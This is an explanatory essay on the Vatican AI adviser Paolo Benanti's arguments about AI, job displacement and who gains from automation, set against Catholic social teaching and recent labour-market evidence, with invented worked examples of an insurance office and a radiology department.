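# Paolo Benanti on AI, work and the economic displacement of labour

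## Who Benanti is, and what the Church taught about work before AI

Paolo Benanti is an Italian Franciscan friar and moral theologian who advises the Vatican on artificial intelligence. He speaks publicly about whose jobs AI will take over and who will collect the money saved. His arguments run from a speech to Italy's Catholics at Cagliari in 2017 to his commentary on *Magnifica Humanitas*, the letter on AI that Pope Leo XIV published in May 2026. He has made them piecemeal, in talks, interviews and newspaper columns, and he bases them on church teaching about work that is much older than computers.

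His academic field is the ethics of technology. He taught at the Pontifical Gregorian University, the Jesuits' university in Rome, from 2008 to 2025 and is now an associate professor at LUISS, a private university in the same city, according to his speaker's biography for the Lucy Family Institute's *RISE AI Conference* at the University of Notre Dame. He has advised Popes Francis and Leo XIV on AI. He also belongs to the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican bioethics body, where he has a particular mandate for AI.

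In 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres chose Benanti as one of 38 experts to draft a proposal for governing AI worldwide. He was the only Italian in the group, as the Jesuit journal La Civiltà Cattolica noted in an interview with him. Italy's Ministry of Economic Development had already picked him in late 2018 as one of 30 experts to work on a national AI strategy, and he later became president of a government commission on AI and journalism.

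His post most directly related to labour is at the Labour Ministry, where he chairs the ethics committee of an observatory on AI and work, according to Decode39's May 2026 interview with him, *The AI encyclical is a compass for the unknown*. These posts are advisory, so he can present arguments to ministers and bishops but cannot make them act.

The word most closely tied to Benanti's name is *algorethics*, his term for ethical limits and values built into the design and use of algorithms. Benanti (2023), in *The urgency of an algorethics*, lists its principles as transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. They come from the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which the Pontifical Academy for Life signed in 2020 with Microsoft, IBM and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Suppose a firm trains software to rank job applicants using records of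 its past hires, and the software gives low scores to anyone with a gap in employment, so that parents who stayed at home with small children drop to the bottom of the list. Nobody wrote that rule, and the applicants never learn of it. An employer who followed the principles would look for the pattern before using the software, tell applicants how the scoring works, and name a person who answers for a wrong rejection. Benanti (2026), in *Protezione dell’uomo e regolamenti*, a column for the business daily Il Sole 24 Ore, objects on political as well as technical grounds that a system that decides who is fit for a job distributes opportunities and risks by criteria that nobody has negotiated in public.

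These principles concern how a system treats the people it judges, and give little guidance on how many people a firm should employ. A hiring program could satisfy all of them inside a firm that is dismissing half its staff. For guidance on employment, one has to turn to the Church's social doctrine. Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, who then headed the Academy, based algorethics on the principles of that doctrine, as Piccione (2023) reported in *Vincenzo Paglia appeals to the need for an ethics of algorithms*.

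### Wages and unions in *Rerum Novarum*

That doctrine, usually called Catholic social teaching, is the body of papal and church documents on economic and social life. It began in 1891 with Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical, or letter in which a pope sets out teaching for the whole Church. Leo wrote that a few very rich men had laid on the labouring poor "a yoke little better than that of slavery itself", and that the old guilds had gone and no other protection had taken their place. He rejected the socialist remedy of common ownership and argued for just wages and workers' associations.

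Leo XIII taught that a wage must be enough to support a frugal worker, whatever the contract says. His opponents held that any wage is fair if the worker freely agreed to it. Leo replied that labour is both personal and necessary. If it were only personal, a worker could sell it for as little as he liked, because his strength belongs to him. But it is also necessary, because everyone has a duty to stay alive and the poor can do so only by working. A man who accepts bad terms because no employer will offer better is therefore "the victim of force and injustice", and his agreement does not make the wage fair.

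Leo XIII considered unions the most important associations for helping workers. He argued that the right to form them comes from the same natural tendency to join together that gives rise to the state, so a state that banned them outright would contradict the basis for its own existence. He also wanted the law to help as many people as possible become owners. The letter had readers outside the Church, including the Australian judge H. B. Higgins, who drew on it in 1907, according to the Australian Catholic University's *Pope Leo warns of AI’s risks to humanity in his first encyclical*.

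Benanti told Decode39 that Leo XIII wrote *Rerum Novarum* because industry had given people accountable to no one control over the living and working conditions of millions. "The issue was power, not technology," he said. The letter's passages on concentrated wealth support his reading, though his summary omits that much of the letter defends private property.

The letter offers less than one might expect to someone whose job has disappeared. Its argument about wages is based on what a worker needs to subsist. If the harm in having no work is that one cannot eat, a generous enough benefit would repair it. The Church's reason for thinking that a benefit would not be enough came ninety years later.

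### The worker as the purpose of work

John Paul II wrote *Laborem Exercens* (1981) as microprocessors were entering industry, and he thought the changes might leave millions of skilled workers unemployed, "at least for a time". He distinguished work in the objective sense, which covers what people make and the tools they use, from work in the subjective sense, which is what work does for the person doing it. A cleaner's work and a surgeon's differ in skill, output and pay, but in both a person plans, decides and develops by acting, and John Paul II found the dignity of work primarily in this subjective sense. He wrote that work is "for man" and not man "for work", and that through work, even hard work, a person becomes "more a human being".

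He called technology man's ally because it eases and multiplies what people do. It becomes "almost his enemy" when mechanisation takes away satisfaction, creativity and responsibility, when it deprives many workers of the jobs they had, or when it makes people servants of the machine. Because job loss is only one of these harms, a clerk who keeps her job but spends the day approving a program's suggestions could also have a grievance under this teaching. Benanti makes a related complaint in his column, where he lists workers deskilled by automation among those harmed by unregulated AI.

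*Laborem Exercens* also teaches that labour has priority over capital. John Paul II counted all the means of production as capital, from natural resources to factories and computers. He ranked capital below labour because people are the cause of production and equipment is their instrument, and because the equipment itself came from earlier people's work. Private owners may hold capital, but their ownership is legitimate only as long as the capital serves labour. He therefore took seriously Catholic thinkers' proposals for joint ownership and for workers to share in management or profits, but he did not prescribe any of them. He did not think nationalisation was enough, because officials can also monopolise control. Benanti comes close to the point about earlier people's work when he writes that the powerful have built their advantage on data that everyone produced, though he does not cite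 John Paul II there.

In another passage, John Paul II warned that educated workers could become a new proletariat if demand for their labour fell while more and more people earned degrees. He was concerned about a mismatch between schooling and the available jobs. He did not foresee machines that could do graduates' work, but he had already extended the "worker question" beyond the factory.

In *Laudato si*, Francis (2015) applied the tradition to the practice of cutting production costs by laying off workers and replacing them with machines. He wrote that technological progress should not aim to replace human work more and more, and that society should keep steady employment for everyone as its goal. He argued partly on economic grounds that layoffs weaken the trust and dependability people need to deal with one another, so a firm that stops investing in people for a quick gain is doing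 "bad business for society". He also supported enterprise, calling business a noble vocation, especially when it treats creating jobs as part of its service.

### Why an income does not make up for the loss

John Paul II wrote that unemployment "in all cases is an evil". In the same paragraph he wrote that society has a duty to pay unemployment benefits, which he derived from the right to life and subsistence. The two statements are consistent only if unemployment does harm that benefits do not repair. Benefits feed the unemployed worker and her family, but they do not give her back the activity through which she was to develop as a person. Francis drew the practical conclusion when he called financial help for the poor "a provisional solution" and said the broader aim was a dignified life through work.

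Suppose an employer replaces a fifty-year-old insurance clerk with software but pays her full salary until she retires. Under the subsistence argument of 1891 she has lost nothing, but under the argument of 1981 she has been harmed, because she no longer uses her judgement every day or has a place where she is responsible for something other people need.

John Paul II's definition of work leaves a gap in the argument. He defined work as any human activity that deserves the name, manual or intellectual, "whatever its nature or circumstances", and he counted women's burden at home as toil like any other. If the clerk spends her paid years nursing a parent or running a parish food bank, she is working in his sense. So the teaching supports the claim that money alone is not enough, but it does not show that the work must be a paid job. Francis's goal of steady employment for everyone needs some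 further reason, perhaps the one about trust. The premise that people fulfil themselves through work is also religious and philosophical. John Paul II grounded it chiefly in Genesis, and he wrote that scientific analysis of technology's social consequences was not the Church's task.

### What automation does to one office

Economists use their own terms for the same events. *Displacement* is the transfer of tasks from workers to machines, which lowers demand for the labour that did them. The *productivity effect* raises demand for labour. Automation makes a product cheaper, so customers buy more of it or spend their savings elsewhere, and firms need more people for the tasks that machines have not taken over. *Reinstatement* is the creation of new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo did most to popularise these terms.

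An invented example shows how they interact. An office of ten clerks processes 10,000 insurance claims a year at a fee of €50 each. Each clerk earns €30,000 a year, and the rest of the revenue goes to the owners and their suppliers. Software then takes over data entry, which had filled half of each clerk's day. Each clerk can now handle 2,000 claims a year instead of 1,000, so five clerks can do the work of ten. The owners cut the fee to €45, which brings in 4,000 more claims and requires two more clerks. The office also hires two advisers, at the same salary, for a new service helping customers whose claims have failed, which earns another €90,000.

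| Stage | Staff | Office income | Wages | Labour's share | Owners and suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 10 | €500,000 | €300,000 | 60% | €200,000 |
| Displacement | 5 | €500,000 | €150,000 | 30% | €350,000 |
| Productivity effect added | 7 | €630,000 | €210,000 | 33% | €420,000 |
| Reinstatement added | 9 | €720,000 | €270,000 | 37.5% | €450,000 |

By the last row, the office handles 40 per cent more claims than at the start, its income has grown by 44 per cent, and it employs nine people instead of ten. Labour's share has still fallen from 60 per cent to 37.5. Different numbers would give a different result, and enough new tasks could restore the share completely, but the mechanism doesn't guarantee this.

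The example holds salaries fixed, but real automation changes them. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson studied 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018 and found that the effects on wages and employment depend heavily on which tasks are automated. Software took over the simple parts of accounting clerks' work and left the difficult reconciliations, which fewer people could do. The clerks' wages rose by 39 per cent and their employment fell by 32 per cent. For inventory clerks, software took over the tracking and pricing that had required training. Their employment grew by 175 per cent and their wages fell by 13 per cent.

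New jobs do appear, such as data scientist, which American statistical agencies did not recognise before 2018. But Autor and Thompson stress that new work usually goes to different people from those whose skills have lost their value; few factory workers displaced by automation became programmers. Similarly, the two advisers in the invented office may not be any of the clerks who left.

Some economists therefore ask for *complementary AI*, also called pro-worker AI, which is meant to make workers more capable instead of replacing them. Such a tool might let a junior clerk settle claims that once needed a specialist. Autor and Thompson see similar opportunities in health care, law and the skilled trades for people with suitable training. Advocates should admit that when more people can do a job, those who already hold it may earn less, as the inventory clerks did.

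John Paul II's interest in shared ownership applies to the last column of the table. If the ten clerks had owned part of the office, they would have received some of the rise from €200,000 to €450,000 as profit, and the fall in labour's share would have cost them less. A clerk who left and kept her shares would still have that income, but on John Paul II's account she would lack the work.

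## 2017 to 2022: the warning that machines would take the best-paid jobs

Italian Catholics met in Cagliari in October 2017 to discuss work at the 48th Social Week, part of a series of national gatherings on economic and social questions that began in 1907. The organisers worried mainly about people who had no work or earned very little from it. In their preparatory document, they counted more than two million young Italians who neither worked nor studied. They also counted more than 400,000 labourers working under illegal gangmasters, for an average wage of €25 to €30 for a day of ten to twelve hours, according to Il Regno's *48a Settimana sociale dei cattolici italiani* (2017). On the third day, Benanti warned the delegates about the threat to well-paid jobs.

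### The argument at Cagliari

Benanti's starting point was that workers now have to reckon with the *macchina sapiens*, his name for a machine that adapts and interprets its surroundings instead of following a fixed routine. A franking machine stamps every envelope the same way until someone rebuilds it, whereas a program that learns to sort complaints by urgency can improve as it receives more examples, without anyone writing new rules for it. CNOS-FAP's *I Gruppi* (2017), a news agency's summary of the round table, quotes him as saying that such a machine "adapts, evolves, mutates".

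He then argued that the more people work on the data these machines learn from, the more jobs machines will do better than humans and at lower cost. As an example, he said that in the United States an average AI produced a better medical diagnosis than an average doctor. He concluded that "the best-paid jobs risk disappearing from our social system", and he called this the first question to face. In the agency's summary, he gives no date for the loss or estimate of its size.

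Those steps don't explain why the best-paid jobs should be more at risk than others. The argument needs two further premises, and Benanti supplied one in an essay in the journal Oikonomia the same month. Industrial machines replaced human energy, he wrote, but they still needed human minds to run them. The new machines have cognitive abilities of their own, so they can do professional work, and he named lawyers, doctors and psychologists as "ever more efficiently replaceable" by bots. On this view, professional work is exposed because so much of it consists of interpreting information.

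The other premise is that replacing a better-paid worker saves more money. Suppose a program costs €20,000 a year and can do either a lawyer's job or a clerk's. Replacing a lawyer who earns €90,000 saves the firm €70,000, while replacing a clerk who earns €24,000 saves €4,000. An employer who cares only about cost will start with the lawyer. Benanti did not spell out this reasoning, but his remark about lower costs suggests it.

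Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the program can do the whole job, the law allows it to replace lawyers, clients accept the change, and cheaper legal advice does not attract so many new clients that the firm still needs its lawyers. Benanti left out this last possibility, which economists call the productivity effect.

His remedy was to "set the trajectories" of the change, so that decisions people had made until then would not pass to machines for the sake of productive efficiency. This addresses a somewhat different problem from the loss of jobs he had warned about. Keeping decisions with people saves jobs only where deciding takes up much of the working day. A hospital, for example, could require a doctor to approve every diagnosis and still employ half as many doctors, if approving takes half as long as diagnosing.

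The Oikonomia essay has the same difficulty. Benanti called doctors and lawyers increasingly replaceable, then a few paragraphs later objected to the habit of presenting AI as a rival, as IBM had done when its computers beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov and the winners of a television quiz. He wrote that engineers never built these machines to compete with people, but to create a new symbiosis between people and their tools. The two claims can be reconciled if the first is about what a machine could do and the second is about what its designers want from it, but an employer need not share the designers' intentions.

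In the essay, Benanti asked that a machine working beside people recognise what they are trying to do and move in ways they can read. A robot arm reaching for a can takes the path that uses the least energy and time, whereas a person reaches in a way that shows everyone nearby which can he is after. Benanti wanted the robot to give up some efficiency so that people could understand it. He also wanted it to adapt to the temperament of the person it works with and adjust its goals to that person's. His example was a robot vacuum cleaner that leaves some of the dust for later because the people in the room have something more important to do.

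Independent bodies would certify all this, using software designed to test other software. He compared this to the CE mark that machinery must carry before it can be sold on the European market. It is a serious proposal for the quality of work, and it would help warehouse workers who work alongside robots, but all four demands assume that the worker still has a job, so it would do nothing for those the robots replaced.

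### The other speakers

Annamaria Furlan, general secretary of the CISL, a large Italian union confederation with Catholic roots, divided workers by age instead of pay. She expected the young and people between 50 and 60 to be the first victims of the change, possibly very soon. She called for a "pact between generations" that would begin from the social function of work, which in practice meant training for both groups, planned with firms. Il Regno reported that she had also been asking parliament for a law on worker participation, which would give employees a formal say in how a firm is run, with elected representatives present where its future is decided.

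Tiziano Treu, a former labour minister who then chaired the CNEL, the state's advisory council on the economy and labour, thought the effect of innovation was "very uncertain, but not determined". He wanted public money to go to environmental and care jobs, which he expected to grow in importance. He also proposed a relay in which older employees would get incentives to stay on and keep learning while they helped younger ones into the job. Benanti could have accepted most of this, since people can only steer a change if its course is not already fixed. But Treu, unlike Benanti, did not predict which jobs would go.

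Stefano Micelli (spelled Miceli by the agency), a business economist at the University of Venice, came closest to contradicting him. He said Italy's successful exporters had stopped competing on scale and now sold quality and customisation, in fashion, design, food and especially wine. They used technology, including made-to-measure machines, but could not rely too heavily on automation because it was skilled people who kept improving the product. He thought this was the only kind of work that could combine manual skill with digital tools and still support a prosperous middle class.

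Benanti's warning was about people like a furniture maker's accountant, her lawyer and the person who writes her catalogue. A machine trained on last year's joints will not replace her craftsmen if her advantage is that they keep finding better ways to join wood. That is a good reply, but it covers only part of the economy.

Giuseppe Notarstefano, one of the organisers, summed up the round table for the delegates by asking for training, support through the change and an exchange of skills between generations, according to CNOS-FAP's *Gentili, Miano, Notarstefano* (2017). His requests were much closer to Furlan's and Treu's views than to Benanti's. With so many young people in the country out of work, lawyers' pay was understandably not the delegates' chief concern.

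### From jobs to decisions

Over the next five years Benanti wrote and spoke more about who makes decisions than about who has a job. The subtitle of *Le macchine sapienti* (2018) pairs artificial intelligences with human decisions, and the subtitle of *Homo Faber* (2018) refers to the "techno-human condition". In *Human in the Loop* (2022) he argued that AI can find correlations in large amounts of data but lacks understanding and moral reflection, so people must remain part of any decision that involves it. This develops the remedy he had offered at Cagliari and has the same limit, because most workers can lose their jobs even if a person remains involved in each decision.

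In a 2020 interview with FBK Magazine, *L’intelligenza artificiale cambia il modo con cui facciamo tutte le cose*, he did return to Catholic social teaching, which he said had responded to the injustices of industry later than other movements. He said the Church now seemed to face a new chapter that required it to say something new, because AI changes how people do everything rather than serving one particular purpose. That would make AI a matter for every trade, not only the professions he had named in 2017.

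The Rome Call of 2020 mentions employment, though not in its six principles. Its signatories committed to AI that does not have greater profit or the gradual replacement of people in the workplace as its sole goal. The word "sole" makes this a weak commitment, because a bank that replaces 500 cashiers with software complies if it also aims to shorten its customers' waiting times.

### Were the best-paid jobs lost?

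Benanti was right about the direction AI would take. For decades economists had expected automation to fall mainly on routine work, and many thought the professions were fairly safe. Generative AI, which can write text and code, reversed the expected pattern. Kinder writes in *The unexpected visionary*, an essay for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, that it is likely to affect knowledge-intensive jobs in law, business and finance most. Passerini and Seghezzi (2026) reviewed the research for the Italian labour institute ADAPT in *IA, lavoro e trasformazione sociale* and likewise found that highly skilled and highly paid occupations tend to be the most exposed, across a wide range of measures.

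Exposure means that AI could change or speed up a person's tasks, not that the job will be lost. Kinder wrote in 2025 that the technology was still mostly helping people with their work. Cazzaniga and colleagues (2024), whose work Passerini and Seghezzi review, found that the occupations that stand to gain most from working alongside AI are concentrated among high earners. A lawyer may therefore be more exposed than a cleaner and also more likely to earn more because of AI.

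*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), a Stanford University study, provides the best-known evidence on actual employment. It uses records from ADP, the largest payroll provider in the United States, to follow millions of workers at tens of thousands of firms. The study groups occupations by their exposure to AI and compares age groups within them. Between late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and July 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by about 6 per cent, while employment of older workers in the same occupations rose by 6 to 9 per cent.

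A firm in trouble may stop hiring young people for reasons unrelated to AI, so the Stanford economists compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firm over the same months. In the August 2025 version of their paper, employment among the youngest workers in the most exposed occupations had still fallen by 13 per cent in relative terms. The losses appeared where AI mostly automates tasks, not where it mostly assists people, and affected the number of jobs much more than pay.

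These are mostly entry-level losses, although some are in well-paid occupations. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly a fifth from its peak in late 2022. Employment also fell among young customer service workers, who were never well paid. The Stanford economists suggest that AI more readily replaces the book knowledge graduates bring than the know-how people pick up on the job. If so, Benanti was right that skilled work was vulnerable but wrong about who in the profession would lose work first, since firms kept senior developers on high salaries and hired fewer graduates to work under them.

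According to Passerini and Seghezzi, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) similarly found that entry-level opportunities in the most exposed occupations shrank by about 14 per cent after ChatGPT's launch, with recent graduates hit hardest. They also found that firms use AI far less than they could in programming, financial analysis and legal support, mainly because of regulation and organisational inertia. Passerini and Seghezzi caution that the evidence does not yet fully establish that AI is causing a bottleneck for beginners. Technology firms had hired heavily in 2021 and then faced higher interest rates, and comparisons within firms may not fully remove those effects.

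The bottleneck could still bring about something like Benanti's forecast later. A law firm that hires no trainees in 2026 will have few partners it trained itself in 2041. Machines may be able to do the partners' work by then, in which case the well-paid jobs will have disappeared without layoffs. Otherwise, the few experienced lawyers left will be able to charge more than ever.

Layoff counts suggest a smaller effect. Goldman Sachs found that companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is roughly 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or discharge more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month. The bank sees AI reducing employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry, which include both well-paid and poorly paid jobs. The total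 also depends on what companies choose to announce. An executive may attribute cuts to AI when the cause was weak sales, or may not mention AI to avoid a dispute with staff. Layoff counts also leave out graduates who were never hired, the group in which payroll records show most of the damage.

Passerini and Seghezzi write that in Italy, the country Benanti was talking about, demand for entry-level roles seems to be rising, in contrast to the early American evidence. They report that about 46,000 Italian job advertisements mentioned AI skills in 2025, or 1.37 per cent of the total, up from 0.71 per cent the year before. Nearly half of them were for jobs outside information technology. But advertisements don't show job losses, and a firm can advertise for one analyst who knows AI while it lets three others go. Although the Italian figures give no sign that Benanti's forecast is coming true,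 they cannot rule it out.

Furlan's 2017 guess was about half right. The young do seem to have been among the first to suffer, at least in the United States. She also expected workers in their fifties to suffer, but in the Stanford data, employment grew in the age groups that include them.

### The doctor and the diagnosis

Benanti repeatedly used medicine as his example. According to an undated report in Il Nuovo Amico, an Italian diocesan weekly, he said at one talk that machines could read a CT scan, an X-ray or a mammogram far more accurately than a doctor and could spot an anomaly at least three years before the disease appeared.

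In 2017 his claim about the average doctor went well beyond the published evidence, which showed success only at narrow tasks. *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (Esteva and colleagues, 2017) described a program that matched 21 dermatologists at telling cancers from harmless growths in photographs. The program could not take a patient's history or decide which test to order.

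Newer systems can do both. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study in Science in which the company's system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The system correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36 per cent. Generalists might send such cases to a specialist, but the system also led on more typical emergency cases, by 80 per cent to 47. At least in simulated cases, a leading system can now do what Benanti claimed, too early, that an average one could.

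Radiology suggests that being better and cheaper is not enough for a machine to remove a job. Radiologists should have been affected before other doctors, because they are among the best-paid physicians, they work on digital images, and software for reading those images has been on sale for years. Yet American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology posts in 2025, 4 per cent more than in 2024, and radiologists' average income had reached $520,000, 48 per cent above its 2015 level. Mousa (2025), who gives these figures in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, found that the software often did worse in hospitals than in tests, that regulators and insurers were reluctant to let it work alone, and that reading images took up just over a third of a radiologist's time.

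An example shows how much that last point matters. Suppose reading takes a third of the time a radiologist spends on each patient, and software halves it. Each patient then takes five-sixths as much of the radiologist's time as before. If the number of patients stays the same, the hospital needs only five radiologists instead of six. If quicker and cheaper scans lead doctors to order 20 per cent more of them, it needs all six again, and if orders rise further, it has to hire more.

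The radiology figures are from 2025, before Microsoft's study in Science, and come from a country that limits how many doctors it trains, which protects the pay of existing doctors. They do not show that radiologists' jobs are permanently safe. A system that could also take a patient's history, order tests and explain the results would leave much less of the job to a person, and a regulator that trusted it might let it work unsupervised. But for at least eight years after Cagliari, machines improved at the task Benanti had picked out while demand for the people who did it rose.

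Benanti gave a reason why a better diagnosis might not settle the matter. By 2019 he was describing the algorithm as a new actor in the "very delicate" relationship between patient and doctor, one that could make medicine more or less humane (Galeazzi, 2019, *Se l’intelligenza artificiale diventa Dio, teologi e scienziati a confronto a Roma*). A year later he told FBK Magazine that when two doctors propose different diagnoses or treatments, neither is necessarily wrong, because in many human choices different answers can each aim at the good. An 80-year-old with a slow-growing tumour may reasonably prefer to leave it alone. She cannot make that decision from an accurate diagnosis alone, so someone has to talk it through with her. Benanti's point does not address whether hospitals will keep paying doctors to do so, which is a question about budgets.

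## 2023 to 2025: generative AI and who receives the gains

In December 2023, a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Benanti restated his warning about skilled work in the Vatican Media interview *L'Intelligenza Artificiale sia al servizio del bene comune* (2023). He said that the first industrial revolution had made blue-collar workers less necessary, and that AI would have an enormous effect on white-collar workers, whose jobs form the middle class. He spent more of the interview on who owns AI and who pays for it than on which jobs would disappear.

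He kept to that emphasis for the next two years. In *The Pope's AI guru on the human impact of tech* (Heuer, 2025), an interview for a magazine of the consultancy Roland Berger, he called machine consciousness a hypothetical problem and thought it much more urgent to discuss how AI affects labour, equality and access to energy and water. By July 2025, in *How the Vatican Is Shaping the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Tews, 2025), an interview for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, he was describing every technology as a way of ordering and shifting power. His example was a metro station, whose location determines who can use the line. He did not mention job losses in the published interview.

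### How AI would widen inequality

Benanti did not set his argument out in order, but his interviews from the winter of 2023 to 2024 supply these steps:

1. AI can do much of the mental work on which middle-class incomes depend.
2. AI is a "multiplier". Where it finds wealth and resources it can increase them, and where they are lacking it can make the lack worse.
3. Very few companies own the leading systems, and everyone else risks depending on them.
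4. Poor countries supply underpaid labour to train the systems and may end up paying for the environmental damage too.
5. The industry will not regulate itself.

Benanti concluded that AI will widen inequality without outside rules, and that the loss of middle-class jobs could do devastating harm to the cohesion of democratic states.

Benanti gave figures only for the concentration of ownership. He told Vatican Media that nine global companies were making the major advances and that each had a market value above a trillion dollars, while Britain's entire GDP was 3.3 trillion. But only five technology companies were worth that much at the time (Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia), and investors valued OpenAI, which had started the boom, at less than $100 billion. The comparison with Britain is also flawed, because GDP measures what a country produces in one year, while market value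 reflects everything investors expect a company to earn in future. His broader point still holds, because few firms can afford to train a leading model and most others pay them for access.

Benanti's claim about the labour behind AI was better supported. He said the best Western tools were "trained with underpaid workers from English-speaking former colonies", according to the Associated Press' *The Vatican's top expert on AI ethics* (2024). He gave no wage or country, but Time magazine had reported a year earlier that Kenyans who labelled violent and abusive text for OpenAI took home less than two dollars an hour.

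Benanti gave no evidence for the multiplier claim, though most of the argument depends on it. He was answering a question about rich and poor countries, so applying the claim to rich and poor people in the same country requires a further assumption. When he spoke about class, he described a different mechanism. He told Agasso (2024), in an interview for the Italian daily La Stampa, that without equity, AI would feed the division into social classes through prejudice. A bank's program that marks down applicants from a poor district would do this regardless of who owned it.

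Some Italian data support his view. According to a memo that the CISL (2025) sent to parliament, 75.9 per cent of people with a degree have digital skills, compared with only 21.9 per cent of those who left school without a secondary diploma. If AI mainly benefits people who already have such skills, it will widen an existing gap.

But a 2023 American study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found the opposite pattern inside one firm. They followed about 5,000 customer service agents whose employer had introduced an AI assistant. With the assistant, agents resolved about 14 per cent more problems an hour on average. Novices improved by about a third, and the most experienced agents hardly at all. AI can therefore narrow the gap between people who do the same job, and Benanti's conclusion would then depend on the gap between workers and owners.

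Horowitz (2024) reported in the New York Times article *The friar who became the Vatican's go-to guy on AI* that Benanti does not believe the industry can regulate itself. This view is slightly at odds with the Rome Call, the voluntary code he helped to launch. He told Heuer that the Call is not binding and does not endorse any company, so he apparently saw it as a way to change engineers' and managers' attitudes while governments wrote the rules.

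### Who keeps the savings

The argument still lacks a step, because the owners of AI do not necessarily own the gains from it. In the invented insurance office described at the beginning, software replaced five of the ten clerks and saved €150,000 a year in wages. Suppose the software costs its supplier €20,000 a year to provide.

If only one company sells such software, it might charge €140,000. The office gains €10,000 and the supplier makes €120,000. If several companies sell equally good versions, competition drives the price down towards €20,000 and the office keeps €130,000. If rival offices also buy the software, competition for customers can lower the fee for handling a claim from €50 to €37 without reducing any owner's income. Customers then receive the whole €130,000.

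Benanti's worry about a few monopolists fits the first case, in which most of the money leaves the office and may well leave Italy. At the Vatican in June 2024 he added that whoever owns the cloud will own the processes that firms run on it, as McLellan (2024) reported in *AI*. More competition would spread the gains further, so the claim about ownership matters to his argument. But the five clerks get nothing in any of the three cases, except perhaps cheaper insurance. Breaking up the monopolies would not help them much, and a government that wanted them to share in the gains would have to tax the winners or give workers a stake in advance.

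Horowitz reports Benanti's fear that AI will change work so abruptly that whole professions will be reduced to menial jobs or nothing, which would strip people of dignity and spread "despair". Benanti said this raised enormous questions about redistributing wealth, but the profile mentions no tax, benefit or ownership scheme that he favoured. Money alone would not resolve his concern, because he worried about dignity as well as income, as John Paul II had.

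The word "abruptly" matters because a profession can shrink gradually without dismissals. If 3 per cent of its members retire each year and nobody replaces them, it shrinks by about a quarter in ten years, though young people who had hoped to enter it lose out. Italy has one of the world's oldest populations, and it is shrinking. According to Horowitz, Benanti was also thinking about how AI could keep the country's productivity up. Both concerns make sense if the outcome depends on the pace of change, which Benanti did not estimate. A machine that takes over an accountant's work after she retires fills a gap, but if it arrives twenty years before then, she loses her job.

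### The vulture remark

Benanti's harshest comment on AI and labour appears in the National Catholic Register article *A Big Reason Why Pope Leo Is So Concerned About AI*. He compared what was happening to "not a canary in the coal mine, as much as a vulture" that was trying to eat our carrion. The article gives no date, occasion or earlier publication for the remark, and the original has not been traced, so it is only second-hand evidence of his views.

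The article's references to recent events date it to June 2025, so Benanti's remark cannot have been a reply to the Stanford payroll study "Canaries in the Coal Mine?", which was published that August.

Miners carried canaries because the birds collapsed from gas while the men still had time to get out, whereas a vulture arrives after a death. Benanti may have meant that AI had already done serious harm to workers, a stronger claim than the evidence of early 2025 supported, or that it was taking jobs already in decline for other reasons. We can't tell which from one sentence without its context. The sentence is also much harsher than his interviews, in which he usually mentioned the benefits of AI too. He told the Associated Press, for example, that AI could lower the cost of medicine and help doctors treat more people.

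### *Antiqua et Nova* on replacing workers

In January 2025, the Vatican published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI that Francis approved. In a passage on employment quoted by the National Catholic Register, *Antiqua et Nova* says that if employers use AI to replace workers rather than complement them, there is a "substantial risk of disproportionate benefit for ..." while many become poorer.

The Vatican's conclusion closely resembles Benanti's, but the reasoning differs. In the note, the danger comes from replacing people, whereas in his interviews it comes largely from who owns the systems. An employer could avoid replacing anyone and still leave the gains with very few people. The insurance office, for example, could keep all ten clerks, use AI to help them handle twice as many claims, and then pay most of the extra income to the only company that sells the software.

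In a June 2024 speech, seven months before the note appeared, Benanti had asked for something like complementary AI. According to McLellan, he wanted AI tools to enrich human beings, who would keep control of the process. His views on the note itself are less clear. In July 2025 Tews asked him about an unnamed "Vatican document", probably this one, and how to tell when AI threatens human dignity. Benanti answered that dignity consists above all in being able to decide the course of one's own life. He suggested that people might need a "cognitive right" to know when a machine is being used to influence their behaviour. He did not object to such a system if it reminded a diabetic to take insulin or made a workplace safer, but he thought it much more serious when it steered people's choice of where to live or work. He did not discuss whether firms should replace workers or complement them.

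### What he asked for in Italy

Benanti made these proposals in Italy and at the Vatican, or to Italian and Vatican media:

| Date | Setting | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2023 | Vatican Media interview | Manage AI by criteria of social justice; seek international agreements based on shared values |
| 3 January 2024 | La Stampa interview | Better ethical education for the citizens who use AI and set its limits; equity as a core value |
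| 15 January 2024 | Associated Press interview, Rome | Regulation that keeps AI compatible with democracy without limiting its development |
| Early 2024 | Knights of Malta conference, before ambassadors | Global governance, to avoid "social collapse" |
| Early 2024 | New York Times profile, Rome | Liability for companies that train chatbots on copyrighted works |
| 21 June 2024 | Conference speech, the Vatican | Openness about how systems work; ethical limits that society chooses |

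Only the copyright proposal would transfer money directly. A journalist whose articles helped to train a chatbot that may now compete with her could claim compensation from the company that built it. Benanti told Horowitz that such claims would be hard to prove, because the companies are "black boxes" and outsiders cannot see what they used. Accountants and call-centre workers usually own no copyright in what they produce at work, so they would gain nothing from the rule.

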